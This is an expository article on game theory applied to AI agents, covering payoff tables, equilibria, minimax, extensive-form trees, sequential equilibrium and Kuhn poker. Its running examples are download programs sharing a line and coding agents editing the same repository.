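# Game-theoretic models of interacting AI agents: normal-form, extensive-form, Bayesian and stochastic games

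## What a game model says about interacting agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where two or more decision-makers affect one another's results through their choices. Examples include an auction, a junction without traffic lights, and two programs bidding for the same advertising slot. The four standard models are a payoff table (the normal form), a tree of moves (the extensive form), a game in which players hold private information (a Bayesian game) and a game whose circumstances change as the players act (a stochastic game). Researchers now apply all four to AI agents, but the models may not fit. Game theorists usually take what each player wants as given and ask how it will choose. What an AI system wants, if it can be said to want anything, and how it chooses both come largely from training, and often nobody has written either down.

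### A small game

Two download programs that share one internet line can each slow down when the line gets crowded or keep sending at full speed. Each must choose without knowing what the other does.

| | Second throttles | Second sends at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **First throttles** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First sends at full speed** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The programs are the *players*, and throttling and sending at full speed are their *actions*. Each cell holds two *payoffs*, the first program's and then the second's. A payoff is the number a modeller assigns to an outcome for one player, where higher is better for that player. It need not represent money or self-interest, since a modeller can include a neighbour's welfare in a player's payoff. The scale is also arbitrary, so doubling all of one player's payoffs and adding seven to each doesn't change its best choices.

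The payoff numbers must reflect how the player ranks gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s that if a player's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), then numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the player acts as if it is maximising their average. A trained program may or may not choose this consistently, and describing it with a payoff table does not show that it does.

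A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation it can distinguish. Here there is only one situation, so a *pure* strategy, one without any randomness, is just an action. If the second program could see the first program's action before choosing, it would have four pure strategies: always throttle, never throttle, copy the first program, or do the opposite. A *mixed* strategy chooses randomly among pure ones and is naturally scored by its *expected payoff*, the average payoff over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

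Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a case with exactly these payoffs. The first player throttles with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25, each drawing its action privately. Both throttle with probability 0.125, only the first does with probability 0.375, only the second with probability 0.125, and neither with probability 0.375. The first player's expected payoff is then

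$$0.125 \times 3 + 0.375 \times 0 + 0.125 \times 5 + 0.375 \times 1 = 1.375.$$

The first player could do better by always running at full speed. Against a neighbour that throttles a quarter of the time, this earns 2, while always throttling earns 0.75. Full speed is therefore the first player's *best response*, a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. In this game, full speed is the best response to anything the neighbour might do.

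A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The only equilibrium in the table is for both programs to send at full speed. A program that switched to throttling would drop from 1 to 0, whereas in every other cell at least one program gains by switching to full speed. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe this as an announcement test: if all the players declared their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. The test checks only whether the strategies are stable, not whether the outcome is good. Each program earns 1 in equilibrium but would earn 3 if both throttled. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the Prisoner's Dilemma.

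### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever one player does for certain, the other can beat. It is also a *zero-sum* game, one in which the players' interests are directly opposed and the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, solves it by asking for the largest amount $V$ that a mixed strategy can guarantee against every possible reply. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and with $r$, $p$ and $s$ for the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, the strategy has to satisfy

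$$p - s \ge V, \qquad s - r \ge V, \qquad r - p \ge V,$$

one condition for each thing the opponent might do. The left-hand sides sum to zero, so $V$ cannot be above zero. Setting it to zero forces the three probabilities to be equal, at one third each. A player who leans towards rock, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, hands an opponent who always plays paper an average of a quarter of a point per round.

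At the other extreme, in *common-payoff* games, every player receives the same payoff. For example, two warehouse robots meet in a corridor and both want to pass, and each can keep left or keep right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play, so if different firms built the robots, one could keep left while the other keeps right, and they would collide. A central planner controlling both robots could avoid this by choosing both moves. Garrido-Merchán argues that, in general, treating a common-payoff game as a single decision over joint actions is correct for a planner but wrong for agents that learn separately, because it preserves the best achievable payoff but loses the information about what each agent will do.

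All other games are *general-sum*, meaning the players' interests are neither fully opposed nor identical. The download programs are an example, and so is most traffic, where all drivers want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. He also noted that in a two-person zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, which need not be true in other games. This difference matters a great deal for AI, because predicting that agents will reach an equilibrium in those other games may leave their payoffs uncertain.

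### A short history

The usual starting point is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which covered two-person zero-sum games and, for larger groups, the coalitions that players might form. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, contrasted that theory with his own, in which players act independently, without collaborating or communicating. In 1953 Harold Kuhn gave the game tree its modern form and Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 modelled players who do not know one another's preferences, and he shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten. Game models came later to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model allowed for one adaptive agent and treated any others as a fixed part of the environment,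 and Littman proposed in 1994 to replace it with what he called Markov games. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls finding out afterwards that these were Shapley's stochastic games, and that the 1953 results were older than the one-agent model he thought he was generalising.

### Where an AI agent fits

In reinforcement learning, a strategy is called a *policy*, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to a distribution over actions. For a program that plays once against one opponent, a policy is the same as a mixed strategy, and the same formula gives its expected payoff.

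The *reward*, the number that the training process uses to adjust the policy, looks like a payoff but is better treated as a candidate for one. Suppose engineers train the download program with a point for every megabyte delivered. Once they ship it, the program typically runs without any reward. If it still behaves as though it were pursuing megabytes, on new lines and against unfamiliar neighbours, then a payoff table in megabytes describes it well. The modeller has to check whether it does. The same reward can also produce very different policies, depending on which other agents were present during training.

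In an early experiment, Littman built a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, with one point for a goal, and trained programs on it for a million steps each. Some used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to and does not account for an opponent that adapts. One Q-learner trained against an opponent that moved at random. Another trained against a second learner of identical design, an early case of *self-play*, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Both then won over 99% of their games against the random player. Against a simple hand-written program, the first won 26% and the second 76%. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger specifically to beat it, and neither policy won a game against its challenger.

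Self-play can thus produce strategies, but it does not generally guarantee that they will be equilibrium strategies. In the same experiment, Littman also used self-play with a learning rule designed for the worst case, and the resulting policy won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger. Optimal play would guarantee a roughly even score, and Littman attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged. Later programs had much greater success with self-play. In *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that even AlphaGo, which beat top professionals at Go, counts as a multi-agent system if its practice opponent is treated as a second agent.

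Unlike a Go player, a *language-model agent* (a language model that takes actions over several steps through text or software tools) has no fixed board or fixed list of legal moves. The model produces text, the surrounding software sends it as a message or runs it as a command, and the result is added to what the model reads before it produces more. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of actions as combinatorial and open-ended, since any string of words might be a move. The agent still has a policy in the strict sense, because the model, its instructions and its sampling settings together fix a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its payoffs are less clear, because an analyst could take them from the rewards used in training, the goal in the agent's instructions or the score an experimenter keeps, and these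 can differ. Developers also train language models by self-play. In SPIRAL, a 2025 system that Hao and colleagues cite, two language-model agents play zero-sum word games against each other while training keeps updating them, and the rules of the game supply the payoffs.

### Predicting, recommending, designing

People build game models for different purposes, and a model can serve one of them well and another badly.

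One purpose of a game model is to predict behaviour. Holt and Roth give two reasons why an equilibrium might be a good forecast: the players may be rational enough to work it out, or they may drift towards it by adjusting to one another over time. In some laboratory games, human players converge quickly on the equilibrium, but in others it remains a poor predictor however long they play. The Prisoner's Dilemma began as a demonstration of this problem, in an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Their subjects, like many since, often managed some cooperation. The second reason seems to fit AI agents better, since training is a process of adjustment. But Garrido-Merchán stresses that the strategies a learning process ends up with can differ from the equilibrium strategies for the same payoff table.

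A game model can also be used to recommend a strategy. Holt and Roth observe that if an adviser counsels every player in a game and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when the others follow it. An AI developer can build the recommended strategy into an agent, though usually into only one of the agents present. In a two-player zero-sum game that is enough, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least the game's value against any opponent. However, it may do less well against a particular opponent than a strategy without that guarantee. Littman's worst-case learner, trained by self-play, won only 54% of its games against the hand-written soccer program, which the Q-learner had beaten by a wide margin despite being easily beaten itself. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee even the equilibrium payoff.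 For example, all warehouse robots keeping left is an equilibrium, but a robot that keeps left does badly if the others keep right.

The last purpose of a game model is to help design the rules that agents face. Holt and Roth give the example of medical hiring. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for students by making offers well over a year before graduation, and a central clearinghouse eventually replaced these early offers. In its current version, which Roth helped design, applicants can safely list jobs in their true order of preference. The operator of the shared internet line could try something similar. If the router penalised a program for sending at full speed while its neighbour throttles, reducing its payoff from 5 to 2, throttling together would become an equilibrium. Sending at full speed together, with a payoff of 1 each, would also remain an equilibrium, so the operator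 would still need a way to predict which equilibrium the programs would settle into.

### Kinds of evidence

Both mathematical and empirical evidence bear on how far this holds for learned agents. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions across a whole class of games, including what is impossible. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Programs trained on games with known rules, such as poker, show how good learned strategies can get when the payoffs are not in dispute. Laboratory experiments with language models show how a model's choices respond to payoffs the experimenter states, which leaves open how it would act where none are stated. Researchers can also run trained systems against one another and fill in a payoff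 table from the scores. This shows how those policies fare against each other, but not what an untried policy would do. Observing agents in markets and shared software shows what they do in open settings, where the observer usually has to guess the payoffs.

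## Normal-form games: the payoff table

A payoff table like the one for the two download programs is a game in *normal form*. Formally, a normal-form game is a triple

$$G = \bigl(N,\ (A_i)_{i\in N},\ (u_i)_{i\in N}\bigr),$$

where $N$ is a finite set of players, $A_i$ is the finite set of pure strategies open to player $i$, and $u_i$ is a function that gives player $i$ a payoff for every combination of pure strategies. If each player $j$ uses a mixed strategy $\pi_j$, player $i$ expects

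$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_{a} \Bigl(\prod_{j} \pi_j(a_j)\Bigr)\, u_i(a),$$

with the sum running over all the cells of the table. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each player makes its random draw privately. Garrido-Merchán notes that this independence is a property of the code that does the sampling and not of the game itself, so a programmer can remove it.

### Two agents in one repository

Suppose two developers each give a coding agent a task in the same repository (the store of a project's code), and both tasks require changing the same function. Each agent can *Push* (merge its own version as written) or *Yield* (rework its change to accommodate the other's). Neither agent learns the other's choice until both have chosen.

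| | B yields | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pushes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both yield, the code works for both developers, though a little less neatly than either wanted. If only one pushes, it gets exactly its own design and the other has to work with what is left. If both push, the changes conflict and neither developer gets anything useful.

The payoffs are invented, but coding agents do face this kind of situation. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of coding tasks for agents that work for separate developers. In 85 of the pairs, the tasks call for clashing edits to the same code, although one implementation could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both tasks succeeded on 62% of these pairs. Two such agents working in parallel, each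 unaware of the other, succeeded on 16%, and the merged code typically met only one of the two specifications. For real projects, *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports a replay of 747 pairs of concurrent pull requests (proposed code changes) made by AI agents. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of pairs from different ones.

For the download programs, full speed was the best response whatever the other program did. In this game, an agent's best response is the opposite of the other agent's action. If the other agent yields, pushing earns 4 and yielding earns 3. If the other agent pushes, yielding earns 1 and pushing earns 0. The pure equilibria are therefore the two cells in which exactly one agent pushes. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken.

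The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If B yields with probability $q$, A expects $3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$ from yielding and $4q$ from pushing. A has no reason to randomise unless these are equal, which happens at $q = 1/2$. The same calculation applies to B, so each agent yields half the time and expects a payoff of 2, and they collide a quarter of the time.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

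Nash's 1950 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses a map from each combination of strategies to the set of best responses to it. By Kakutani's theorem, some combination is among the best responses to itself. A year later Nash published a version that needs only Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid region without holes into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. In this version's map, each player calculates how much it would gain by switching from its current mix to each pure strategy, counting any loss as zero. It then adds these gains to the corresponding weights in its mix and rescales the weights to sum to one.

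In the repository, if both agents push for certain, each would gain 1 by switching to Yield. The map adds this gain to the weight on Yield, so the weights on Yield and Push go from 0 and 1 to 1 and 1, and rescaling then makes each one half. This is the mixed equilibrium, and the map leaves it unchanged. In general, at least one of the pure strategies in a player's mix earns no more than the mix as a whole, so the map adds nothing to its weight. If the map added weight to any other strategy, rescaling would shrink the first strategy's weight. The map can therefore leave a point unchanged only if no player can gain by switching, which makes the point an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that repeating the adjustment leads to an equilibrium.

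Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. The repository game is symmetric, and its only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one. If both agents are copies of one model, receive equivalent instructions and have nothing to tell them apart, they will yield with the same probability, which rules out both pure equilibria. A developer in charge of both copies could make them always yield, giving each a payoff of 3, but then either copy could gain by pushing instead.

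For two-player zero-sum games there is an older and stronger result, the *minimax theorem*, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Let $M$ be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let $y$ and $x$ be the mixed strategies of the row and column players. Then

$$\max_{y}\,\min_{x}\; y^{\top} M x \;=\; \min_{x}\,\max_{y}\; y^{\top} M x .$$

The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player. The two are equal, and this common number is called the *value* of the game. Because they are equal, neither player is worse off if the other learns its probabilities in advance, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

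von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives the standard proof, in which the two sides are the solutions of a pair of linear programs that a general theorem forces to agree. He prefers a little-known argument by Loomis, which uses induction on the size of the table. Take the column player's best mix. If every row earns exactly the ceiling against it, and every column likewise holds the row player to exactly its guarantee, then the guarantee and the ceiling are the same number. Otherwise some row, say, earns less than the ceiling. Delete it. The smaller game has a value by induction, and that value cannot be below the old ceiling, because the column player could then have blended a little of its new mix into the old one and lowered the ceiling in the full game. So the row player can guarantee the ceiling even without the deleted row.

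In the repository game, which isn't zero-sum, the strategies with the best guaranteed payoff don't form an equilibrium. An agent can guarantee itself at most 1, by always yielding. If both agents always yield, they get 3 each, which is more than they get in the mixed equilibrium.

### Several equilibria

The prediction that the two coding agents will be in equilibrium is very weak on its own. Agent A's expected payoff could be 1, 2 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. No single observed outcome could disprove the prediction either, because the mixed equilibrium gives every cell a probability of one quarter.

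Multiple equilibria are much less of a problem in two-player zero-sum games because, as Nash noted, the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The repository game lacks this property. If each agent follows the equilibrium in which it pushes, both push and both get 0.

The effects of a rule change are also hard to predict. Suppose the repository's owner lowers each agent's payoff to −4 when both push. The two pure equilibria don't change. In the mixed equilibrium, however, each agent yields with probability 5/6, collisions fall from one in four to one in 36, and each agent's expected payoff rises from 2 to 8/3. As with the penalty on the shared internet line, the effect depends on which equilibrium the agents play, which the table doesn't determine.

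When a game has several equilibria, something outside the payoffs has to determine which one the agents play. This might be a convention, such as letting the agent with the older task push, or the history of a learning process, since different learning rules can lead to different equilibria. For one of his own examples with several equilibria, Nash remarked only that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them.

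### Correlated equilibrium

Agents can also use a shared random signal to decide who pushes and who yields. The simplest is a coin toss that both agents see. If it lands heads, A pushes and B yields, and if it lands tails, they swap roles. Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974. Suppose a device picks a cell of the table at random, with probabilities $\sigma$ that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player its own part of that cell. The distribution $\sigma$ is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by disobeying its recommendation while the others obey theirs. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$, this requires

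$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other players.

In the repository, let the device choose each of the three cells other than (Push, Push) with probability 1/3. An agent told to push knows that the other has been told to yield, so obeying earns 4 and disobeying earns 3. An agent told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to push or to yield. Obeying earns $\tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 2$ and pushing earns $\tfrac12\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 2$, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying. Each agent's expected payoff is $(3+1+4)/3 = 8/3$, which is more than the coin toss gives.

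The agents can't do better on average. If the device recommended (Yield, Yield) more often than either of the other two cells, an agent told to yield would push, because the other agent would be likely enough to yield too. Privacy matters for the same reason. If both agents could see that both had been told to yield, each would want to push.

The device can be simple. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, retell an example of Aumann's in which the device draws one of three outputs and tells each player only whether one particular output came up. For the coding agents, a small service could draw a number from 1 to 3, tell A only whether it was 1, and tell B only whether it was 3. An agent pushes if it is told "yes" and yields otherwise. Garrido-Merchán describes the general software version as a random seed shared by all the policies. The drawback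 is that no policy can then run without access to the signal.

Coordination tools for coding agents are usually cruder. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents claim tasks by writing lock files into a shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the later one to choose another. This changes the rules of the game, because the later agent can't disobey. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, describes advisory leases, which are closer to recommendations because they reserve a task for one agent but other agents can ignore them. Since everyone can see who holds a lease, it works more like the public coin toss than like Aumann's private device.

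Whether agents will obey depends only partly on payoffs. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents at the software company Cursor that held locks too long, forgot to release them, or updated the shared coordination file without taking the lock at all. These failures look more like mistakes than attempts to gain an advantage, and the inequality above does not protect against mistakes. Cursor got better results by having planner agents create tasks for worker agents, which did not coordinate with one another.

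### What fits in a table

The payoff table suits choices that players make without knowing what the others have chosen, as Leyton-Brown and Wright explain in *Game Representations*. The choices can happen at different times, as long as no player learns of another's choice in time to react to it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with nine scripted scenarios. A tool that warned agents about clashing edits worked when one task followed another, but when agents worked concurrently, the warning came after the edit, too late to help. Across all nine scenarios, the tool reduced merge conflicts only from 13 to 12, while a planner that scheduled the work in advance reduced them to zero.

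A table can also describe a choice among whole policies. The textbook chapter *Representations of Games* notes that an "action" in the normal form can be an entire controller, a program that determines everything an agent does. The players could then be developers who each choose an agent to deploy, with payoffs equal to the average results of running those agents together. The table reduces everything that happens during a run, including messages and repairs, to one number per developer.

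That compression hides timing and threats. Suppose B sees A's move before choosing. One of B's pure strategies is then to push whatever A does. If A expects this, A's best response is to yield, so these two strategies form an equilibrium worth 1 to A and 4 to B. But the equilibrium rests on a threat that B might not carry out, because if A pushed anyway, B would get 0 by pushing and 1 by backing down. In the table, the threat is a column like any other. We need the game tree to tell whether the table has lost strategic information here or only made it harder to see.

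A one-off table also leaves out what agents learn as they work. In a simulation of 32 simple scripted agents, Sarkar found that leases alone reduced the share of completed work that duplicated a teammate's from 78% to 64%. The share fell to zero only when agents could also look up which tasks were already done. A modeller can account for such observations in a table by listing every possible plan for responding to them, but the list soon becomes enormous. An agent that checks ten yes-or-no facts about the repository before choosing Yield or Push can face $2^{10} = 1024$ situations, so it has $2^{1024}$ pure strategies, a 309-digit number.

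The table also grows with the number of players. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, it has $k^n$ cells, and each cell holds $n$ payoffs. For 16 agents like Carlini's, choosing only between Yield and Push, that makes 65,536 cells and 1,048,576 payoffs. Regularities in the game can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. If the agents are interchangeable and each one's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the other 15 push, 32 numbers are enough. Without such regularities, researchers can still choose a few trained policies and estimate a table for those alone.

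## Extensive-form games: order of moves and what is observed

A game in *extensive form* is a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches an end point, where every player receives a payoff. Each earlier node is either a player's node, where that player picks the branch, or a chance node, where the branch is random with fixed and known probabilities. A chance node can represent a shuffled deck or a software test that fails at random one time in fifty.

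The tree also records what the players observe. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Every node in the group must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish the nodes. A pure strategy picks one action at each of the player's information sets. A *behavioural strategy* picks a probability distribution over actions at each information set, and the player makes a fresh random draw whenever it gets there. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play starts.

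Trees suit interactions in which there is always a next move, but continuous time is harder to handle. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, proves that a game written as paths of action over time is well defined only if the moments of play are essentially well-ordered, meaning roughly that each moment has a next one. Two coding agents that push to a shared server meet this condition if the server accepts one push at a time.

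### Moving second in the repository

Suppose agent A chooses first between Push and Yield, and agent B sees the choice before making its own. The payoffs stay the same.

*Backward induction* solves a tree like this by starting from the last move. If A has yielded, B earns 4 by pushing and 3 by yielding, so B pushes. If A has pushed, B earns 0 by pushing and 1 by yielding, so B yields. A therefore expects 1 from yielding and 4 from pushing, so A pushes, B yields, and they earn 4 and 1. Seeing A's move does not help B, because 1 is the lowest of the payoffs B gets in the equilibria of the simultaneous game (1, 2 and 4).

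B now has four pure strategies, because it can react differently to each of A's moves.

| | B always yields | B always pushes | B copies A | B does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pushes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

This table has three pure Nash equilibria. In one, A pushes and B does the opposite, as backward induction predicts. In another, A pushes and B always yields, which gives the same payoffs but includes a bad reply to a move that A never makes. The third is the familiar one, in which A yields only because B threatens to push regardless. Nash equilibrium allows this because the threat doesn't lower B's payoff as long as A yields. The threat doesn't have to be certain, since A does at least as well by yielding as by pushing if B would push back with a probability of 3/4 or more.

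Calling the threat empty assumes that B will choose its best response once A has pushed, but a trained policy may not. If A always yielded during training, B never encountered a push, so no reward corrected its response to one. B might then push back after deployment, even if yielding would give it a higher payoff. B's developer could also make the threat credible by fixing B's policy and showing it to A before A moves, though the developer's choice would then be the first move in a larger game tree.

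If B cannot observe A's move, B's two nodes form a single information set. B can no longer copy A's move or do the opposite, so only the first two columns remain, and they are the table of the simultaneous game. A's node is still the root of the tree, but swapping the agents' positions would not change the table.

### Subgame perfection

Reinhard Selten formalized the objection to empty threats in 1965. A *subgame* starts at a node that is alone in its information set, includes everything that can follow, and never contains only part of an information set. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. When B can see A's move, one subgame starts after Yield and another after Push, and only "B does the opposite" is a best response in both.

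Selten at first called such equilibria simply "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he judged that name premature and introduced a stricter test, now known as *trembling-hand perfection*. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in games where players choose every action with at least some small probability, as if by mistake. If A sometimes pushes by mistake, B would sometimes have to carry out its threat, so B does better to drop it. Exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent deliberately tries actions that look inferior, can have a similar effect because it gives the other agents experience of moves they would otherwise never face.

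### Why hidden moves require beliefs

A trivial change to the game can stop subgame perfection from ruling out an empty threat. Suppose A attaches one of two commit messages to its push, and B sees the push but not the message. The message doesn't affect the payoffs. B now has two nodes after a push, one per message, and they share an information set, so no subgame starts at either. The equilibrium in which A yields and B always pushes is therefore subgame perfect, although B's threat to push is still empty.

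Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by making beliefs part of the solution. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of behavioural strategies and, for every information set, a probability distribution over its nodes. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Sequential rationality*: at every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal given its beliefs.
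- *Consistency*: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players choose every action with positive probability and these probabilities approach the equilibrium strategies.

The limit is necessary because Bayes' rule does not define beliefs after an event of probability zero. In the commit-message game, B earns 1 by yielding and 0 by pushing at either node, so no belief justifies the threat.

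In other games, the outcome depends on the beliefs. Suppose A can yield, push a full rewrite or push a small patch, and B sees only whether A has pushed. The rewrite has the same payoffs as the old Push. After a patch, A and B get 3 and 1 if B yields, and −1 and 3 if B pushes. If B believes that a push is a patch with probability $\mu$, it expects $3\mu$ from pushing and 1 from yielding, so it pushes when $\mu$ is above 1/3. In one sequential equilibrium, A pushes a rewrite and B yields. In another, A yields because B would take any push for a patch and push back. A never pushes in this second equilibrium, so consistency does not restrict $\mu$.

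Checking the limit in the consistency condition by hand can be awkward. Graf, Engesser and Nebel showed in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* that both conditions can be written as one finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities, so computer algebra can be used on the problem.

A learning program can have inconsistent beliefs even when nothing surprising happens. If B uses records of A's earlier versions to infer what A has pushed, its beliefs fit those versions and may not fit the current one. Garrido-Merchán points out that this problem has no single-agent counterpart. Off-belief learning, a 2021 method, avoids it by computing beliefs from a fixed reference policy.

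### Memory and Kuhn's theorem

A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it knew or did. Formally, all the nodes in each of its information sets must share the same history of its own earlier information sets and actions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that for such a player, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same probabilities over end points, whatever the other players do. The converse also holds. A player with perfect recall can therefore randomise separately at each information set without reducing the expected payoff it can achieve.

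An agent without perfect recall can lose a lot by randomizing separately at each move. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender secretly picks heads or tails and an attacker then picks heads or tails twice. The attacker gets 1 if it avoids the defender's choice both times and −1 otherwise. In equilibrium, the attacker picks heads twice or tails twice, with equal probability, and wins half the time. An attacker that remembers its first pick can do this by choosing at random once and then repeating its choice. If it forgets the first pick, and picks heads with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second time, it wins with probability $pq$ against tails and $(1-p)(1-q)$ against heads. It cannot raise both above 1/4, so the best average payoff it can guarantee falls from 0 to −1/2.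 A developer could restore the 0 with a mixed strategy, by tossing a coin before play to decide which of two deterministic policies to install.

For a learned agent, an information set corresponds to an *action-observation history*, the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy that takes the full history as input has perfect recall, and a behavioural strategy is such a policy. A network that receives only the current observation lacks perfect recall, as does a language model whose context window has dropped the start of the session. Garrido-Merchán concludes that perfect recall is a property of the agent's architecture rather than the task. Two agents with the same instructions and payoffs but different context lengths therefore face different games, and Kuhn's theorem may apply to only one of them.

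### Kuhn poker

Kuhn also devised a very small poker game that researchers still use as a test case. According to *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024), Kuhn observed that it already captures central aspects of deception, such as bluffing. Two players each put in one chip and receive one private card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and the first player then folds or calls. The higher card wins any showdown.

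Each player knows its own card and the betting so far. The first player has three information sets at the start, one per card, and three more after it checks and the second player bets. The second player has three after the first player checks and three after the first player bets. The game therefore has 12 information sets, six per player, with two actions at each, so each player has $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies.

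The six deals are equally likely. In one equilibrium, the first player always checks. The second player then bets with a king, checks with a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. If the second player bets, the first folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen a third of the time.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's average payoff |
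|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Second bets, first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Second bluffs 1/3 of the time, first calls 1/3 of bluffs | 2/3 |
| Queen | King | Second bets, first calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Second bluffs 1/3 of the time, first calls | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both check | 1 |

The payoffs add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives the value of the game to the first player, −1/18 of a chip per hand.

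The bluffing rate makes the first player indifferent between calling and folding when it holds a queen and faces a bet. The second player always bets with a king and bets a third of the time with a jack, so when it bets, it holds a jack with probability 1/4. Calling then earns $\tfrac14\cdot 2 - \tfrac34\cdot 2 = -1$, the same as folding.

The second player also needs a plan for responding to a bet, even though the first player never bets in this equilibrium. It must fold a jack, call with a king, and call with a queen exactly a third of the time. If it called less often with a queen, the first player would gain by bluffing with a jack, and if it called more often, the first player would gain by betting with a king. The second player is willing to randomise with a queen only if it believes that an unexpected bet comes from a jack with probability 1/4. In the game's other equilibria, the first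 player bets with a jack at some rate up to 1/3 and with a king three times as often, so this probability is 1/4 by Bayes' rule. It stays at 1/4 as the rate shrinks to zero, which makes the belief consistent.

### The sequence form

The payoff table for Kuhn poker has $64 \times 64 = 4096$ cells, although the game tree has only 30 end points. Most of the table is repetition because a pure strategy specifies what to do with a jack, a queen and a king, but a player holds only one of these in any hand.

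The *sequence form*, which von Stengel (1996) proposed in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, avoids the repetition by replacing complete plans with sequences of one player's own moves. The first player has four sequences for each card: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. Adding the empty sequence makes 13, and the second player also has 13. Each sequence $\sigma$ gets a weight $x[\sigma]$, the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the moves in it. The empty sequence has a weight of 1, and for a first player with a king, the other weights satisfy

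$$x[\text{bet}] + x[\text{check}] = 1, \qquad x[\text{check, fold}] + x[\text{check, call}] = x[\text{check}].$$

The same two equations hold for the other cards. Perfect recall is essential here because it ensures that only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set.

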